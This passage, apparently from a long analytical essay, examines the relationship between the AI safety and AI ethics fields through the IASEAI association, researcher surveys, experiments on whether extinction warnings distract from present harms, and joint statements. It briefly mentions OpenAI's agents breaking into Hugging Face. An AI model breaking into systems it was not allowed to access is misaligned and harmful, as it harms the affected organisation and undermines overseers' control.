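The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the most deliberate attempt to provide one. It began on the safety side, growing out of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian network whose director sits on the association's first council. Stuart Russell, now the association's president, chaired a steering committee that first met in May 2024, and the association became a registered non-profit that November.

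The steering committee included people from both fields. doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, an online reference page, lists Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark alongside Alondra Nelson and Kate Crawford, who is known for her work on the labour and natural resources that AI consumes. The list also includes Microsoft and IBM employees, but not Gebru or Bender.

Much of the money for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) comes from the safety side of the old dispute. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $1.85 million in February 2025 and another of $1.95 million in July 2026, according to its two notices titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025, 2026). Both grants were for general support, so the association can spend them on ethics as freely as on safety. Still, an ethics scholar who thinks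 that safety funders set the agenda would notice where this money comes from.

The first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. ICT4Peace, which took part, describes an audience from universities, industry, government and civil society. The programme had more than 40 talks, with sessions on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment. Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the pause letter two years earlier, took part, as did Tegmark, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. Attending the same conference is only a small commitment, but Mitchell and Tegmark had previously answered each other through reporters.

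The association held its second conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. The programme included a full-day workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?", according to *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26* (Werner, 2026), a blog post from a company that took part. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms where Nathan Walker presented an index of AI and human rights. The other speakers came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates governments on their AI policies, and WITNESS, which helps people document human rights abuses on video.

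More than 800 people from 65 countries attended the Paris meeting, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, a short summary of another outlet's article. The summary describes the meeting as one about AI safety, and how many attendees came from each field is unknown. Organisations can also join as affiliates, as CDAC Network and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have done. CDAC Network's director chairs a working group on transparency and the "right to know".

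Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in the association's proceedings, praise it for bringing the fields together but note that its call for papers still tends to sort safety and ethics topics into separate tracks. They would like it to run joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together and that use reviewers from both fields.

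## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

Surveys can show what researchers value, which is hard to learn from their papers and co-authorship. Several teams have asked thousands of AI researchers what worries them about AI. Most respondents work in neither AI safety nor AI ethics, and some had probably thought little about extinction or discrimination beforehand. People on each side of the dispute between the two fields can still find support in the results, partly because the answers depend so much on how the questions are worded.

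### Opposite headlines

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its rounds have ranged from 352 to 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In October 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 86 per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 79 per cent for manipulation of public opinion, 73 per cent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 per cent for AI worsening economic inequality. More than 30 per cent chose one of those two ratings for every scenario, including biased systems that worsen injustice.

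AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Serious concern about false information (83 per cent) and manipulation (77 per cent) had hardly changed, and between 69 and 72 per cent were seriously concerned about authoritarian control and about inequality. Fewer were seriously concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent) or an AI that causes a catastrophe (43 per cent).

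AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and about half of the respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. More people gave such an estimate than were seriously concerned about a catastrophe, but the concern question covered only the next thirty years, so someone who expects disaster in the 2070s could give a high probability without reporting serious concern.

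*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London. The team wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Only 3.4 per cent of answers named existential risk.

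| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote an article headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

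### Serious and first

The headline doesn't follow from the result. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still answer "fake news" when asked for one worry. Similarly, if a hundred doctors all called lung cancer extremely serious, but only three named it as their biggest worry about their patients' health, nobody would conclude that the other 97 were unconcerned about it.

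In the UCL survey, a large majority of respondents worried that AI would hurt some members of the public more than others, and almost all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Only 4.5 per cent of the answers named bias and 3.8 per cent named inequality, but it would also be misleading to infer that researchers are indifferent to injustice.

The figure of 3 per cent also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues defined their categories. They counted alignment and control, "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk. Together, all these categories come to at most 12 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories and some respondents were not thinking of catastrophe.

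Respondents can call all eleven AI Impacts scenarios serious, so the ratings show little about their priorities. Asking for one worry makes them choose, but leaves out whatever they would have put second. "Serious" is also ambiguous, since a scenario may concern people because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a survey of the public, avoids this ambiguity by using separate sliders for how likely advanced AI is to produce extreme income inequality in the next decade or two and how much that would affect society.

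None of these questions measures how much of one aim a person would give up for another, which the test of weight requires. A researcher could learn more by asking people to divide a million-dollar grant between research on losing control of AI and audits of hiring software, because someone who gave all the money to one project would reveal more about their priorities than someone who called both extremely important.

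For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts rate something anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their own ratings. The experts scored the severity of risks in their own areas of expertise from 1 to 5 and estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. Then everyone chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most.

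Concentration of power ranked near the top for both severity and concern. Its average severity was 3.47, almost level with the 3.49 for dangerous AI capabilities, and 23.5 per cent of the experts chose it among their top three concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. But the two rankings often differed. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth for severity. Races between developers tied for the highest severity score but were not among the five most common choices.

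The result for concentration of power is the best sign of common ground in any of these surveys, because Saeri and colleagues defined this risk to include both a few organisations' control of powerful AI and the unfair distribution of its benefits. Both fields worry about such control, and ethics scholars have written a great deal about unfair distribution. The experts estimated an 11 per cent chance that concentration of power would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies adopted pragmatic precautions. They gave the same figure for inequality and unemployment, and 9 per cent for misaligned AI.

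However, these experts may not have had the same events in mind. Saeri and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy. One expert might imagine a stock market crash and another a permanent dictatorship, and both would report a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on one type of harm. The broad definition makes it easier for experts to agree that inequality could be catastrophic, but harder to tell whether they agree about anything more specific.

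A smaller poll from October 2026 also found people holding both concerns. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost two thirds thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by ten points.

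### Who answers

About nine in ten people invited to the AI Impacts and UCL surveys did not take part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 replies, from about 4.3 per cent of the people they invited. They assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. More than three quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81 per cent were men.

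People who worry about extinction may be especially willing to answer a survey about it. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups that AI Impacts could identify in advance, but AI Impacts could not compare response rates by people's unstated opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that AI Impacts treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the survey's reliability, perhaps partly because AI Impacts had explained its methods too briefly.

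Each team asked a question that suited its interests. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and asked for the odds of extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues study the social side of science and asked an open question. Neither team was dishonest, but citing one survey without the other is unwise.

The choice of whom to count as an "AI expert" can matter even more. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American AI experts in 2025, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect over the next twenty years. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of people who work on AI and language technologies, only 33 per cent had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. Both groups were more optimistic than the public.

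The largest surveys are also old for this subject. The UCL answers date from mid-2024 and the latest AI Impacts answers from December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less at the venues where it recruits.

### What they say about fairness, accountability and companies

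The UCL team asked more directly about the values the two fields claim to share. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Only a quarter would let AI companies train models on any publicly available text or images.

Among researchers in industry, 43 per cent said that companies should need a creator's explicit permission before training on their work, compared with 47 per cent in universities. Such a rule would make some respondents' own jobs harder, so supporting it is better evidence that they care about fairness than agreeing with a general statement would be. It is still weak evidence, since nobody had to act on the answer.

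Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, but open-sourcing such models worries many safety researchers, so this finding is less favorable to an alliance. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source", so some respondents may have meant something safety researchers could accept.

In the Delphi study, experts rated seven kinds of people and organisations by how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median vulnerability of AI users, and of non-users affected by AI, was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The affected non-users scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them mostly scored 4 or 5. Saeri and colleagues conclude that without enforceable standards and liability from governments, vulnerable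 people have little recourse and developers have little reason to act.

An ethics scholar could have written that conclusion, but Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as obligation, capability and causal influence, so the experts were judging who should fix the problem. Accountability also depends on whom the developers must answer to. One expert argued that victims should not bear responsibility because they lack the power to reduce the risk. People who agree on that could still disagree about whether victims should sit on the body that decides which risks are acceptable. Few AI researchers in the UCL survey seem to have had this question in mind. Only 0.1 per cent of the written answers, a handful, named a lack of public involvement as the main worry.

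### Beliefs about AGI

O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents whether AGI was inevitable, but not whether they belonged to either field. Fifty-one per cent agreed that it was, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. People who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent of those who did not) and less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). These results fit the argument by Bristow and colleagues that expectations about the technology explain much of the disagreement between the fields.

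People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name privacy as their main worry (5 per cent versus 2 per cent). If belief in powerful AI made people forget present harms, they should have been less likely to do so. But privacy is only one present harm, and the percentages are small.

Personal experience may also affect what people worry about first. About 8 per cent of women named bias, compared with 4 per cent of men. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected a difference like this because feminist sociology holds that people in marginalised groups notice different problems. If the two fields recruit different kinds of people, that may explain some of the difference in their priorities.

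### Inside the safety field

Interviews give a closer look at what safety researchers think. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked his 17 experts to imagine a world that had avoided a catastrophe and explain how people had prevented it. He also asked which research would most reduce existential risk and what mistakes the safety community had made, and he wanted their own opinions instead of deference to others. These questions gave the experts little reason to mention discrimination, so we could conclude little if they didn't. The question about mistakes gave them the best opportunity to say that the field had neglected people whom AI already harms.

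*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, treats safety researchers as an epistemic culture, a community with its own ways of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues cite it to support their claim that AI safety has prioritized long-term and speculative risks over more immediate ones that affect groups unequally.

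That claim is about the field's priorities, which may differ from a person's own values. If a prize competition offers money for essays on misaligned AI, an entrant who also cares about wrongful arrests will leave them out of her essay. To learn her values, someone would have to look at what she does when no prize is at stake.

Ahmed has also criticised the field more harshly. The summary of her interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describes a community that keeps itself going by reproducing a sense of urgency. It also attributes much of AI safety to American hostility to China and the fear that an authoritarian country will build AGI first. This second criticism applies better to people who want America to win the race than to those, such as Yudkowsky, who want everyone to stop. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*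 gives a gentler account, in which researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, escaping academia's burdens but perhaps losing some of its strengths.

### The people nobody sampled

None of these teams set out to sample AI ethics scholars and compare their values with those of safety researchers. AI Impacts recruits from five general AI conferences and a machine learning journal, but not from FAccT or AIES, the kind of conferences Margaret Mitchell regards as the top venues for work on AI and ethics. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she says she ignored her invitation because she seldom answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to make their voices heard.

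The UCL team searched for papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Its survey would have reached ethics scholars only if they had papers listed under one of those subjects, and their answers would then have been mixed with those of thousands of engineers. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to examine in depth the parallel communities that work on documented present harms. The survey by Bo and colleagues included people from both sides but grouped them by type of research.

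The comparison is therefore lopsided. Readers know ethics scholars' values mainly from essays and interviews by a few prominent people, such as Gebru and Bender, who chose to enter the dispute. Hundreds of others who publish at FAccT may share their opinion of AI safety or may never have thought about it. The safety side has a milder version of this problem, since Yudkowsky speaks for far fewer researchers than his fame suggests.

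A better survey would not be hard to design. A survey team could find most of the people to ask in the two collections of papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled. It could give both groups the same choices, such as whether to accept an audit law that covers only frontier models, and ask for their reasons. It would still have to persuade busy people like Mitchell to reply.

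## Tests of whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is a causal claim, so researchers can test it. If it is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present harms than people who haven't. Present harms should also get less attention, money and legislation than they would have without talk of extinction. Large experiments have tested the prediction about readers. There is much less evidence on money and laws, because nobody can observe what foundations and parliaments would have done without the warnings of 2023.

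### Reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best test on readers, three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

The experiment divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with some opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their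 impact would be.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them in advance, and adjusted their p-values to account for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms.

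| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
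| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one from February passes the stricter test. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought the impact of present harms would be smaller. The distraction argument predicts such a fall, and the result only just misses the usual threshold. The fall disappeared in June, when the group was larger. The simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small effect on how serious people think present harms are is still possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

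*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, claiming that extinction warnings clearly increased concern about present harms. The February result supports this, but the June results are too weak to confirm it.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered straight away. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably heard warnings of extinction too, so the experiments measure the effect of a few more headlines, not of several years of news coverage. As in the AI Impacts surveys, participants could also rate every harm as serious, whereas legislators with limited time for AI have to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, sign a petition for responsible AI and say which policies they supported. Those answers would test the distraction argument more directly, but their article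 concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact.

A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the result may not hold in reverse, and that reading about discrimination might still make people care less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about present harms, so their data could be used to test this, but their article discusses only the effects of the headlines about extinction.

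### Students asked about safety first

People on the Effective Altruism Forum have also discussed a smaller experiment by Daniel Friedrich. *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* describes the project, which he completed in four weeks for an AI governance course in October 2023 and then released as a preprint. He surveyed 82 people, mostly or entirely students, and varied whether they answered questions about AI safety or AI bias first.

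Students who answered questions about safety first supported policies against AI bias more strongly, with an effect of 0.23. They were no less concerned about bias on any measure, including how important they thought the problem was and how much they supported policy and research funding for it. Asking about bias first did not reduce concern about safety either. Students who were more concerned about one problem also tended to be more concerned about the other, with a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

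These results are encouraging but uncertain. If 0.23 is a standardised coefficient, as seems likely, its p-value with 82 people is about 0.04. Friedrich made at least six comparisons, three measures in each direction, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about a quarter of the time. The order of the questions could also have influenced answers through politeness, since someone who has just called for action on one danger of AI may feel inconsistent refusing it on the next. The study is too small to establish that talk of safety helps efforts against bias, but it agrees with the larger experiments in finding no distraction.

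### After the warnings of 2023

For *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, looked for non-experimental evidence. He examined policy, internet searches, Twitter followers and grants after the pause letter and the other warnings of that spring.

Grunewald found plenty of new policy on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. He counts the British government's AI Safety Summit as weak evidence of distraction, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had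 said they thought existing international and national processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation.

For internet searches, Grunewald modelled statistically how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, controlling for interest in AI generally. For ten of the topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation. It also went with a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". He mentions copyright as a possible exception but not AI ethics, where the fall is small but its confidence interval, from −0.24 to −0.02, excludes zero.

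Searches for AI ethics and copyright nevertheless rose a good deal over the whole period. The model can explain this only if they would have risen even more without the talk of extinction. Grunewald admits that the model omits some factors, such as news events that send people to search for several topics at once. Interest in Bender is also an odd measure of interest in present harms, because many people may have looked her up after reading about the quarrel.

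The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also renewed its support for Gebru's institute at a higher annual rate. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The later Humanity AI programme was larger.

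Money for safety was growing as well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one leading argument for existential risk, puts the Future of Life Institute's funding for such work at more than $600 million. The release of ChatGPT probably helped both fields raise money, so the growth in both doesn't show that either helped the other, but it does count against the idea that they compete for a fixed sum.

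Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, once argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He has since said that he was wrong, and the LessWrong post quotes his reasons. He thinks the argument has failed both for individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and for the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, ethics and safety advocates have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is more persuasive than agreement from a safety researcher would be. The order was a fragile gain, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

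AlgorithmWatch still defends the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, says that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the language of that year's statement on extinction and moments later praised American companies' voluntary rules. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

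The earlier events in this sequence may not have caused the later ones. Von der Leyen may have wanted weaker rules because European companies complained about the cost. Economic priorities were also an obstacle for ethics scholars before 2023. *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of American federal AI policy, concludes that these scholars had remarkable success in getting social and ethical questions discussed, but that officials mostly added these questions to a traditional strategy built on economic and geopolitical goals.

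Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went through the distraction argument step by step and found a similar problem. Many critics hold that talk of existential risk brought more hype and investment to AI. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the pace of development then made people worry about extinction. They accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to police themselves could distract from present harms. But an executive could make the same offer while talking about fake news, so this charge doesn't depend on talk of extinction.

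### Worry and attention

Research on climate change suggests why these findings may not settle the matter. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear pushes out an old one. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested this using the Covid-19 pandemic in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

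In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and also found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. The residents rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid-19. But in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) found fewer tweets about climate change when there were more Covid-19 cases and deaths.

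If AI works the same way, people could stay just as worried about biased software while journalists and legislators spent less time on it. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, but the distraction argument is mostly about attention. The comparison is imperfect because a pandemic has little to do with the climate, whereas extinction and biased software both concern AI. A reporter hired to cover one may also write about the other.

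Journalists find harms as well as report them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage, traces the idea of "algorithmic accountability" to press investigations. If a newspaper moved its only AI reporter from covering benefits software to covering superintelligence, regulators would lose a source of evidence, even if readers cared as much as before about people who had lost their benefits.

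Public concern may not keep legislators' attention on present harms either. Daniel Schiff (2024), in *Is technology governance changing*, found that American federal policymakers followed the public's discussion of AI in general, but that the public led them to AI's ethical implications only when it was discussing AI's economic side. So officials may drop the subject of discrimination even if public worry about it does not fall.

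### Testing people who divide a budget

An earlier experiment shows how researchers could study officials directly. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes emails sent with an AI think tank to about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021. The researchers varied the message at random and recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over a basic message, and stories, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition error, raised it by 34 per cent. Legislators responded to ethical messages as much as to economic ones. The emails did not compare extinction with present harms, but a new version could.

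A research team could send one third of a group of legislators a story about losing control of AI, one third a story about a wrongful arrest, and the rest a basic message. A week later, it could offer them all briefings on AI catastrophe, AI discrimination and rural broadband, held at the same hour. If the distraction argument is right, fewer of the legislators who read about losing control will choose the discrimination briefing than of those who got the basic message. If the catastrophe briefing instead draws its extra attendees from the broadband briefing, talk of extinction has taken attention from broadband rather than from AI discrimination.

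Sample size would be a problem. If 4 per cent of the basic group chose the briefing on discrimination, a study of 7,300 people would probably detect a fall to 2.5 per cent but would usually miss a fall to 3.5 per cent.

The team could give foundation staff a similar choice, with $10 million to divide. Suppose staff who have read nothing about extinction give $3 million to reducing present harms from AI, $1 million to preventing catastrophe and $6 million to fighting malaria. Staff who have read about it might give $3 million, $3 million and $4 million, so the extra money for preventing catastrophe would come from malaria. Or they might give $1 million, $3 million and $6 million, so it would come from present harms, as ethics scholars fear.

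An experiment would still use invented money, so the team would also need records of real decisions. It could find legislators who took on an adviser from a safety-funded fellowship, as Senator Heinrich did, and compare them with similar legislators who did not. The team would count the bills on present harms that each group sponsored before and after the advisers arrived. Legislators who ask for such advisers may already be losing interest in discrimination, so the comparison would need several years of records from before the adviser arrived. Repeated surveys of officials are also feasible. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares answers from 2022 and 2023, before and after the pause letter.

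### When warnings help

Warnings of catastrophe might also strengthen demand for rules on present harms, if people who fear AI want governments to control all uses of it. The evidence for this is mostly about regulation in general. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. But people often say they were moved by an argument they have just read, and those who support "regulation" may be thinking of a ban on superintelligence rather than rules on hiring software.

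*AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes the consultancy Engagious' plan for focus groups held after the attack on Hugging Face. Moderators would begin with people's current concerns about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to the need for regulation. Participants in an earlier round had treated the catastrophic risks as conjecture. When the moderators described the attack, which most participants had not heard of, many were horrified and the message became much more persuasive.

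*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives safety advocates a similar reason to talk about present harms. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have an interest in finding a message that works.

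An ethics scholar might welcome these results and still distrust the method. Engagious' plan uses a worker's fear of losing her job to make a warning about catastrophe more credible, but the resulting regulation might not protect her job. Researchers could test whether she benefits by asking separately, after the warning, about a law on frontier models and a law on hiring software. Friedrich's study of students comes closest to this test, because he asked specifically about policy on bias.

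Good news about AI may distract from present harms more than talk of extinction does. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. The messages lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidies to help people adopt AI.

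## Joint statements and who signed them

Joint statements show which researchers, officials and campaigners agreed to the same text. Since 2023, safety researchers and ethics scholars have had several chances to sign the same statement, but at first they mostly signed different ones.

### The statements of 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter and the reply to it, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement imposed no obligations, so the executives could sign it and continue building AI.

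In June, members of the fairness conference FAccT issued their own statement. They wrote about harms such as biased algorithms that deny people health care, and asked policymakers to use methods researchers had already developed for auditing or resisting AI systems.

A researcher could have signed both statements without contradicting herself, because each leaves out the other's subject. For the same reason, neither helps much in finding common ground. Someone who signed only the extinction statement may have cared a great deal about biased health software, but her signature would not show it.

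The *Manhattan Declaration* (2024) came closer to bringing scholars together. Its signers, who described themselves as AI scientists and technology-policy researchers, called for an inclusive, global effort to understand what AI can do, and they mentioned near-term risks and harms. Bengio co-sponsored it, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Alondra Nelson is a professor, published it. But it mainly asked scientists to work together across borders, which few scientists would oppose.

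### How much a signature reveals

Drafters who want many signatures tend to choose vague wording, which makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer cares about. Suppose that 25 of a hundred ethics scholars care about preventing extinction for its own sake. Campaigners show all hundred a blunt statement demanding a ban on training the most powerful models. Fifteen of the 25 sign it, and so do 15 of the other 75, perhaps because they want to weaken the companies. Half of the 30 signers care about preventing extinction for its own sake, so a signature raises the chance that a scholar does from 25 to 50 per cent.

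Now the campaigners offer a vague statement in favour of keeping AI safe. Of the 25 scholars who care about extinction, 23 sign it, as do 66 of the other 75. Scholars who care about extinction make up 26 per cent of the 89 signers, almost the same as their share of all hundred scholars. The vague statement gets three times as many signatures as the earlier one, but a signature on it is almost no evidence that a scholar cares about extinction.

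Like blunt wording, personal risk makes a signature stronger evidence of support, because a scholar who might lose her job or friends by signing is unlikely to do so for a cause she hardly cares about. Organisations' signatures need more caution, because they show what a few leaders decided, and thousands of members may disagree.

A person who signs a joint statement passes the first of the four tests because she has publicly claimed to hold the value. Whether she passes the others depends on how precise the statement is and what she gave up to sign it.

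### Three longer statements

Three statements from 2026 had more room for detail than the one-sentence statement from 2023. The table compares all four.

| Statement | Main signers | Fairness | Accountability | Corporate power | Present harms | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads | absent | absent | absent | absent | a global priority |
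| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | unions, faith groups, campaigners, some scientists | shared prosperity, but nothing on discrimination | liability and criminal penalties | no monopolies or bailouts | harm to children, addiction, loss of privacy | absent, but a ban on superintelligence for now |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI company employees | absent | "oversight", undefined | only the pressure to compete | absent | loss of control, without the word |
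| Call for a moratorium, September 2026 | civil society organisations | racial and gender justice among the signers' fields | certification, civil and criminal liability | a central complaint | fraud, surveillance, misinformation, lost jobs | "existential threat", on the word of experts |

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, brought about 90 people to New Orleans in January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests included church leaders, conservative academics and union officials, and that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The guests ratified a text drafted at earlier workshops, and the institute published it on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

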